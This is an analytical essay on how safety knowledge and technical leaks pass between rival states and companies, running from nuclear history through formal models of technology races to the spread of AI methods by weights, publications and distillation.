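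However, the ban on exchange was not complete. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a later arrangement with Britain, the *modus vivendi* of 1948, for exchanging some technical information, including on health and safety. A visit to the United States also convinced John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, that the chimneys needed filters. The chimneys were already so far along that the filters had to go at the top, and engineers nicknamed them "Cockcroft's follies".

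Terence Price, a newly recruited British physicist, had already calculated what a fire could release through an unfiltered chimney, so Britain had the knowledge it needed about this hazard. The chairman of the design committee, a senior engineer, dismissed the calculation, telling Price, "Don't be so silly lad."

American experience was also only partly applicable to Windscale. The large plutonium reactors at Hanford were water-cooled, a design Britain rejected partly because it lacked a big enough isolated site. The closest American counterpart, an air-cooled research reactor at Brookhaven, started only about two months before the first Windscale pile. When the fire broke out in 1957, the British had years of their own measurements. American data could most plausibly have helped at the design stage, but whether they would have prevented the fire is conjecture.

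The weapons programme certainly put pressure on the piles. In 1950 staff found that the metal fins on the fuel cans absorbed too many neutrons. They clipped a million fins by hand in three weeks, according to Arnold, quoted in Lowry (2017). By 1957 Britain wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could prevent it, and the piles were making tritium, which they had not been designed to do. This demand made it harder to shut them down and fit better instruments. It is much harder to show that the schedule caused the decision to apply a second heating on 8 October, because the operators made that decision after misreading the temperatures.

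The 1946 Act may have added to the pressure indirectly, but it was at most a contributing cause. Persuading the United States to resume nuclear cooperation was only one of Britain's reasons for wanting a hydrogen bomb.

The British government withheld safety information after the fire. The Atomic Energy Authority wanted to publish Penney's report in full. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused because it might shake public confidence. He was also worried about its effect on a new nuclear agreement with the United States. When he presented a less technical version to Parliament, he said he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). The full report stayed secret for thirty years.

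Even Christopher Hinton, whose organization had built the piles, was not allowed to see the report on the Windscale fire, although he now ran the electricity industry, which was about to operate graphite reactors. Lorna Arnold said in Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* that trying to hush things up does the most harm. There is no sign that secrecy caused another accident in this case. The new power reactors had a different design, and the fire still led to a reorganization of nuclear safety and the creation of an independent inspectorate.

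### What Chernobyl's operators were not told

The Chernobyl power station used a Soviet design called the RBMK, with graphite as the moderator and water as the coolant. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, more neutrons were left to sustain the reaction and the power could rise.

The control rods had a second flaw. Operators slow a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below each absorber, and when the rod was fully out, there was water below the graphite. An emergency shutdown then happened in this order:

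1. The descending graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel.
2. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction near the bottom sped up.
3. The absorber arrived a few seconds later and slowed it down.

With most of the rods out, the shutdown button could therefore briefly increase the power.

On 30 November 1975, operators were restarting the first RBMK reactor at Leningrad with few control rods in the core. Power surged in one region, fuel overheated and radioactive material escaped. The Soviet government kept the accident secret, and the designers made only limited changes. In 1983, physicists directly measured a flaw in the control rods while starting a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer's organization told the other RBMK stations that it planned to restrict the complete withdrawal of rods, but it never did.

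Chernobyl's operators were required to keep a minimum number of rods in the core. Their instructions presented this rule mainly as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it. During a test on 26 April 1986, the operators let the number fall far below the minimum, and the reactor exploded within seconds of their pressing the shutdown button.

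At an international meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials put most of the blame on the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the United Nations' atomic agency, largely accepted this in its first report. After Soviet commissions released more information, the group revised its findings in *INSAG-7* (1992), which gave much more weight to the reactor's design and withdrew some of the accusations against the operators. For example, Soviet officials had said that the rules forbade long operation below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The group still criticized the operators for how they ran the test. It also found that Chernobyl's staff had not known the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organizations involved did not exchange such information.

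Chernobyl is far better evidence than Windscale, because we know which fact was missing, who had it and who needed it. An operator who knew that the shutdown system could raise the power would have had a strong reason to stop the test. But the designers knew about the flaw and could have corrected it without telling anyone. Soon after the accident, engineers added absorbers to the cores, raised the minimum number of rods and made the rods move faster.

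Warnings can also fail to reach operators when there is no state secrecy. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators wrongly reduced the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to its other customers. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and much of the reactor's core melted. Soviet secrecy made this kind of failure more likely and harder to correct, because neither journalists nor outside experts could ask about Leningrad.

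### The claim about Bondarenko and Apollo 1

Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, died in March 1961 after a fire in a test chamber in Moscow. He had dropped alcohol-soaked cotton wool onto a hot plate, and the chamber's oxygen-rich air fed the flames. The Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Some writers have suggested that NASA would have been more careful if it had known how Bondarenko died.

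NASA already had evidence that materials burn fiercely in oxygen. American test chambers filled with oxygen caught fire twice in 1962, and in 1965 a fire in a navy diving chamber with extra oxygen killed two men. NASA had flown its Mercury and Gemini capsules with pure oxygen, and their success probably made the danger seem manageable. Apollo 1 was at greater risk than a capsule in space because it contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal atmospheric pressure. It also held a lot of flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards.

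The claim that Soviet secrecy contributed to the Apollo fire is weak. News of a cosmonaut's death might have made the existing warnings more vivid, but American engineers would have learned little from it. NASA's managers had underrated the evidence they already had.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals can also share safety knowledge on purpose, because an accident or theft in one country may endanger the other. The United States did this with the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe. In late 1962, John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it.

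The principle of an early lock was simple enough to explain in a speech, so Soviet engineers could design their own locks without the United States revealing its circuits. The Soviet Union did develop locks, but it is unclear how much American openness sped up their development.

China later asked the United States for direct help with lock technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought back the request from a visit to China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reason is puzzling, because the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power, and its ban on helping to make weapons is meant to stop them from spreading to states without them. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.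 By 1994 Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia had given China the help instead.

### Working with Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States feared that somebody would steal nuclear material from Russia's impoverished weapons complex or hire away its scientists. Congress paid for a large programme to secure weapons and materials. In 1992, Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues also began working directly with the Russian weapons laboratories.

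Much of this work went into systems to protect and account for nuclear material. A fence or a detector is easy to deliver, but a plant also needs staff who can measure its plutonium, keep reliable records and notice when some is missing. Russian and American scientists built these systems together over many years. They started with joint research in basic science, which gave them reasons to trust each other before they worked on sensitive sites.

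Hecker thinks the American programmes helped Russia avoid a nuclear security nightmare. He helped create the cooperation, so he has a stake in its reputation, and nobody can measure how many thefts it prevented. But the security systems were a real achievement, especially for two countries that had been enemies a few years earlier.

### The exchanges with China

Hecker hoped to repeat this with China. After meeting its weapons scientists, he and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that Chinese warheads probably lacked two safety features. One is *one-point safety*, which means that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosives produces no significant nuclear yield. The other is an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. China relied on strict handling rules instead.

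The American government approved exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories in July 1994 but confined them mostly to safeguarding nuclear material and preventing the spread of weapons. A committee from six agencies supervised them. The Chinese weapons scientists had wanted to work on basic physics, and the American laboratories lost much of their connection with them. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration of a complete system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

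The exchanges ended in 1999 amid allegations of spying. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, an advanced American missile warhead. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that spying had probably sped up Chinese work, but thought China had used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts, including for safety, before abandoning them.

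The formal exchanges are an unlikely source of the W88 leak, because China had the information by 1995 and the first workshops took place in 1996. Less formal visits had begun in 1978, though, so the dates do not rule out a leak through those visits. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the period in question and so is not a neutral judge, says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

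From 2004 both sides tried to revive the programme. A Chinese general insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but American officials would accept only "legal". Cooperation resumed mainly with civilian bodies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, it improved security at eleven facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker does not know how far the better practices spread to the weapons complex. A Chinese counterpart told him that only about 100 of the 20,000 employees at China's weapons academy worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

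Unofficial contacts lasted longer. Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organization, strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security. NTI held an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026 to keep the discussion going (NTI, 2026).

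### Why some transfers succeed

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American efforts to share safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that a government's willingness to help is often not enough, because the method also has to be transferable. A speech or a document can explain a simple method, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so experts from both sides have to work together closely, which they can rarely do unless they already trust each other.

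Secrecy and distrust limited how much the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. *The New York Times* reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on equipment and training for this purpose. The American government decided against sharing the locks it used on its own weapons, partly for legal reasons and partly because the locks could reveal too much about those weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American technology might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs, and they limited American access to their sites.

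| Recipient | Safety method | Contact between experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Early weapon locks | Very little | The principle became public; its effect on Soviet locks is unclear |
| Russia, from 1992 | Protecting and accounting for nuclear material | Close, over many years | Extensive joint work |
| China, 1994–99 | Mainly protecting and accounting for nuclear material | Growing, then cut off | A demonstration, and later improvements at civilian sites |
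| Pakistan, from 2001 | Security equipment and training | Limited by distrust | Equipment and training, but no American locks |

The Chinese case partly supports Ding's argument. Officials permitted work on safeguards but restricted the basic science that the weapons scientists wanted, and the Americans then lost touch with the people best placed to make the warheads safer. But a political scandal ended the exchanges, and it could have stopped a simple transfer too. Unlike China, Russia also needed money urgently. The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of complexity.

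Ding's argument also implies a trade-off. Sharing complex safety methods requires the most contact, and contact gives each side more chances to learn what the other wants to hide.

### Does safety help make a rival more dangerous?

This trade-off has arisen in practice. Cox's committee began by investigating two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, over technology that reached China when Chinese rockets launched their satellites. Better reliability makes a launch safer but also makes a missile more effective. Investigators concluded that China had benefited significantly, and the companies paid fines of $14 million and $32 million.

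China's last nuclear tests also served both safety and weapons development. Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more tests to improve safety. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, the July 1996 test demonstrated the safer explosive, and the series also helped China develop warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. Information on how to make warheads safer could easily have helped China shrink them too.

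Visitors also gained information. Agnew took rock samples from the Chinese test site back to Los Alamos, where they could help analysts interpret the tremors from Chinese tests. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence, and their hosts knew these three were not weapons scientists. Much of what the Americans learned was about China's capabilities. Such knowledge may reduce the risk of misjudging a rival, but a host could reasonably see the visits as spying.

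One way to limit these leaks is to share principles and let the recipient do the engineering, as the United States did with the early locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly considers risk-management procedures and incident reports safer to discuss than technical methods. Sharing only principles works best for simple ideas, and Russia's plants would have gained little from a general description of good record-keeping.

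A different objection is that safety makes risky conduct more comfortable. A government with reliable locks may be more willing to send weapons to the front or keep them ready to fire. A rough measure of the danger is

expected unauthorized uses = number of exposed weapons × chance for each weapon

If a lock halves the danger from each weapon, the total danger falls only if the government exposes fewer than twice as many weapons. This concern applied to Pakistan, which was thought to store its warheads apart from their missiles, because locks might have encouraged it to put them together. Critics also worried that American help would look like a reward for building the bomb.

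Good evidence of this effect is hard to find. The United States began fitting the locks at the start of the 1960s, and by the late 1960s it had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, more than twice as many as when it began. The timing fits the objection, but the build-up was already under way, and American commanders had resisted the locks because they feared that a missing code would stop them from firing in a war.

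## What models of races say about leaks and caution

Researchers can use a formal model to test whether a smaller lead would make the leader of a technology race take more risks, with everything else kept the same. They can't run that test on a historical case such as the Manhattan Project. But a model's results are only as reliable as its assumptions. Models of technology races give different answers about whether a leak makes disaster more likely, mainly because they make different assumptions about what competitors can do with what they learn.

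### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues built the model on which much of the later work rests, and Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized it. In the two-competitor version, each side chooses how careful to be, one side wins, and the winner puts the technology to use. A disaster hurts both sides equally. The model has these quantities:

- Capability, *x*, is how well a competitor would do if it took no precautions. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
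- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the probability that the winner avoids a disaster.
- Performance is *x* − *s*, so complete safety costs one unit of performance.
- *Enmity*, *e*, is how much worse it is for a competitor if the rival wins safely than if it wins itself. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe win by the rival 1 − *e*.
- *Decisiveness*, *m*, is how strongly a small advantage in performance determines who wins.

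In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), an enmity of 0.4 means a competitor regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and an enmity of 1 means it regards the two as equally bad.

Competitors may know both sides' capabilities (public information), only their own (private information) or neither. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins, meaning that decisiveness is unlimited.

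### A technique leak in numbers

Suppose that both capabilities are public. The follower can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. It will prefer to lose if

(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − gap

where *s* is the leader's safety. The left side is what a win by the leader is worth to the follower. The right side is what the follower would get by cutting its own safety just enough to win. Rearranging shows that the follower holds back as long as *s* is no more than the gap divided by *e*. The leader therefore chooses

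leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and gap ÷ *e*

This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. With an enmity of 0.9, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A technique leak that halves the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 doubles the risk of disaster, from 0.33 to 0.67. If the gap had been 1.2, losing the same 0.3 would not have raised the risk, because a gap of 0.9 still allows complete safety.

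The formula also holds only if the leader notices the leak. A leader that does not notice keeps its safety at 0.67 although the gap is now 0.3. A follower that knows this can win with a safety just under 0.37. The risk of disaster is then about 0.63, slightly less than if the leader had noticed. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine this case, but it follows from their assumptions.

A leak is less dangerous when enmity is lower. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, so that the loser would have less to envy. If the companies pledge half the prize and regard the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 effectively falls to 0.56. After the leak in the example, the risk would be 0.47 instead of 0.67. The pledge would have this effect only if the companies believed that the winner would pay.

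A leak can also bring in new competitors. With *μ* at 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and public information, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average risk of 49 per cent for two teams and 73 per cent for five.

### A capability leak in numbers

A capability leak leaves the gap as it is and changes only what the competitors know about it. In the two-competitor model, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of *x* ÷ (1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. When both capabilities become public, it switches to the gap divided by *e*. Below the maximum, the news therefore makes the leader more careful if

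gap > *x* × *e* ÷ (1 + *e*)

and less careful if the gap is smaller than that. With an enmity of 0.9, the gap has to be more than about 47 per cent of the leader's capability. A leader with a capability of 1, for example, chooses a safety of 0.53 when it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.3, it raises its safety to 0.78. If the rival's capability turns out to be 0.8, it cuts its safety to 0.22.

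Averaging over all possible capabilities shows whether openness is safer before anyone knows how large the gap is. These figures come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, again with an enmity of 0.9:

| Maximum capability, *μ* | Risk if neither capability is known | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
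| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

At this level of enmity, public information is slightly safer than private information when *μ* is below about 1.44, and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold, but it has a cube where the 2013 formulas imply a square, so the figures here are based on the 2013 formulas.

The switch happens because different races are dangerous under each condition. Any two competitors of similar strength will cut their precautions when information is public, even if both are very capable. When information is private, only weak competitors take large risks, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both sides are weak. As the range of possible capabilities widens, a race between two weak competitors becomes rare much faster than a close race does.

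In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race is safest when competitors do not know even their own capability. Each then has an even chance of winning and little reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. They treat this as a limiting case, since real competitors know something about their own projects.

### When luck also decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker performer win sometimes. Competitor 1's chance of winning is

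exp(*m* × performance 1) ÷ [exp(*m* × performance 1) + exp(*m* × performance 2)]

where exp is the exponential function. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and over 99 per cent when it is 50. Cutting precautions gains little when luck matters this much, so low decisiveness generally makes a race safer.

It also changes the effect of a capability leak. In simulations with *μ* at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As the middle row of the table shows, the difference at these values disappears again as decisiveness grows without limit.

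Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a project, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when teams are refining a familiar technology. If so, revealing progress would be safer early in a race than near the end. This is hard to check against history because nobody has measured decisiveness separately from how competitors behaved. For example, a decisiveness value of 6 does not correspond to any known stage of the wartime bomb project.

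### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models so far, each competitor decides once and cannot react to what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's.

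If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the percentage growth in profit from continuing alone has fallen to the rate at which disaster is likely to occur. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues to endanger both. When the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, still exist, so this is a warning about what could happen and not a forecast. In the simplest version, racing forever is an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds

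(*λ* − *α* + *β*) ÷ (*r* × *α*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which disaster threatens, *α* the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, *β* the loss from its rival's progress and *r* the rate at which firms discount future profits. With the paper's illustrative values (*λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time. The limit is higher for a more dangerous technology because firms gain more from stopping.

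Faster news about a rival does not always encourage restraint. A firm that suspects its rival may never stop can wait for proof before stopping itself, and it loses little by waiting if detection is quick. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the odds that a rival is willing to stop are only about 1 to 11. The firms can still agree to stop together if the average delay in detection is longer than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for the other, and both race to disaster. Below about 0.56 units, restraint is possible again because a firm can stop first without losing too much.

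In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster threatens only while the most advanced firm is ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or *pace*, which means keeping level with safety research. With *g* as the speed of safety research relative to the top speed of development, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

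| Danger of racing | Possible outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Racing; lasting pacing breaks down |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Pacing; unconditional racing breaks down |

Both limits fall as safety research speeds up, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

The paper then adds a *deployment lag*, a period in which a firm's newest model exists but its rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed gains

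extra lead = lag × (1 − *g*)

before its rival can respond. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development and the lag is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. It fails at any lag when the danger is low and can survive any lag when the danger is high. Racing also remains a possible outcome at every lag, so revealing internal progress sooner would make restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

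These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, because the competitors learn something different in each case. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. If it learns instead that the rival has slowed down, it has a reason to slow down too, provided that it can still respond.

### What happens if everyone publishes everything

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a gap of zero makes disaster certain. Yet Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that AI companies would slow down if none of them could ever get ahead. Gan models three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. At the pace that is best for them as a group,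 it would last 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

In this model, companies would choose the slower pace on their own if each immediately published every finding about capabilities. Research would no longer give any company a lead, and it would advance all their systems together, so each company would face the full danger its own research created.

The two models differ on equal competitors because they assume different rewards for taking risks. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, one of two equals can still win by dropping its precautions. Under Gan's ideal openness, a company that works faster gains nothing over the others. A single stolen technique is much closer to the first case, because it narrows the gap between competitors but one of them can still win. Gan notes that even voluntary releases fall short of the ideal, because companies publish late, keep some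 research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

The figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The reasoning about openness is more useful than the exact number of months.

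### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

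A player's own risk of losing everything also rose in proportion to how often they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The finding about falling behind came from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent. The odds are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. Among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the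 estimates were in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's choice and race position both narrowly missed statistical significance.

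The rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only players who won or tied could suffer the loss, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. A nuclear or AI disaster, by contrast, could harm the loser as much as the winner. The experiment is weak evidence about capability leaks because every player could see the opponent's progress throughout. A direct test would hide this information from some pairs and reveal it to others.

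*Humans Are More Diverse (2026)* reports that leading AI language models followed more extreme strategies than people did in the same game. Results from human players may therefore be a poor guide to races in which AI systems make some of the decisions.

### What the models leave out

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, capability is a matter of luck, so nobody can steal it or protect it. Real leaks depend on effort, and security competes with safety for money and staff. Suppose the leader in the earlier example could prevent the leak by giving up 0.1 of its capability. Its gap would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster would rise from 0.33 to 0.44. That is worth doing only if the chance of a leak was more than one in three. A follower faces a similar choice between stealing and doing its own research.

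Espionage also tends to inform only one side, as Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project did, and none of the three information conditions covers this case. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying spying and voluntary disclosure in future work.

The models also leave out imitation. The one-shot models can represent a leak only as a sudden change in capability, whatever is holding the follower back. But a leak may also show which approach works, which would raise decisiveness as well as narrow the gap between leader and follower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that thefts less ambitious than copying an AI model's *weights*, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run it, could still erase much of a leader's lead.

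A follower that catches up may run dangerous tests of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined this possibility by making the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Both sides in the model then chose less safety, because each had less control over the outcome.

The most doubtful assumption is about what leaders do with a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability only helps a team win, so a leader always uses any surplus for safety. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its leaders learned in late 1944 that Germany was far behind, although the war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point because its firms profit from extra capability. Even a firm without an active rival keeps increasing its capability until the danger outweighs the gain, and a leader whose capability is far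 ahead of safety research may keep racing to protect its position.

Delay reduces danger only if it also produces useful safety knowledge. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both competitors gain this knowledge at the same fixed rate, so waiting makes the technology safer however little they invest. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. If researchers learned nothing in that year, a slower project would spend longer operating a dangerous system.

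## How AI knowledge reaches competitors, and how fast they catch up

In formal models, a leak suddenly raises a follower's capability. In the AI industry, a leak can give a rival a finished system it can run the same day, or only the news that an idea works. How much time the leak saves depends on what the rival gets and how much work remains.

### Five kinds of AI knowledge

Model weights are the easiest form of AI knowledge to use because they are a computer file. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to make plutonium, but the weights do not show how to train a better model.

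Published methods also spread within days, but readers need skill and chips to apply them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. This showed that the method worked, but the small model was not a rival to R1.

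Unpublished training methods are harder to obtain, and companies guard them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. The verdict did not establish that the files saved anyone time.

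Staff take their skill with them when they change jobs. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including several who had co-written its GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude, and it released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders' tacit knowledge probably helped a lot, but they also had large investments and a published paper to work from.

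The least a rival can learn is that something works. OpenAI gave its competitors this kind of knowledge in September 2024.

### What OpenAI revealed with o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counts it among the first such models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems) into one score. After reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model.

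OpenAI said that o1 improved with more *reinforcement learning* (training by trial, error and reward) and with more computing time on each question. It did not publish the training details. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. Its researchers had given a model problems whose solutions a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers. This training raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The finished R1 scored about as well as o1 on the same competition.

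OpenAI's secrecy therefore kept a method that gives similar results out of public view for only about four months. It is less clear how much o1 helped DeepSeek. The announcement of o1 showed that reasoning models deserved heavy investment, but DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning technique it used for R1 seven months before o1-preview appeared. Like the Soviet designers who learned from the American Bravo test, DeepSeek's researchers had already done much of the groundwork they needed to make use of the news.

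### What distillation can transfer

*Distillation* means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers collect the teacher's answers to many questions and then adjust the student's weights to make the same answers more likely. In simplified form, they choose the weights that maximize

sum over all questions of log(probability that the student gives the teacher's answer)

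Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. It does not give the student's developers the teacher's weights or training method. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is an unusual kind of leak, because the competitor sells the answers the student learns from.

Early experiments suggested that distillation transfers less capability than it seems to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human judges rated the models' answers highly, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training answers did not cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better underlying models.

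DeepSeek later got much better results by using worked solutions instead of ordinary chatbot answers. It trained a medium-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba on solutions written by R1, and the model scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition. The same model scored only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's researchers still thought that surpassing the model that wrote the solutions would require stronger underlying models and more reinforcement learning.

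Distillation can therefore save a follower a lot of work on skills the teacher model already has, especially when its answers include reasoning. Both experiments used students much smaller than the best models of their time, so they do not show how much distillation helps a company whose model is already close to the leader's.

### The September 2026 advisory

American accusations against Chinese companies grew through 2026. In February, OpenAI complained about distillation in a memo to a House committee, and Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo in testimony that April. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a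 23 April memo in which the White House made a similar accusation.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

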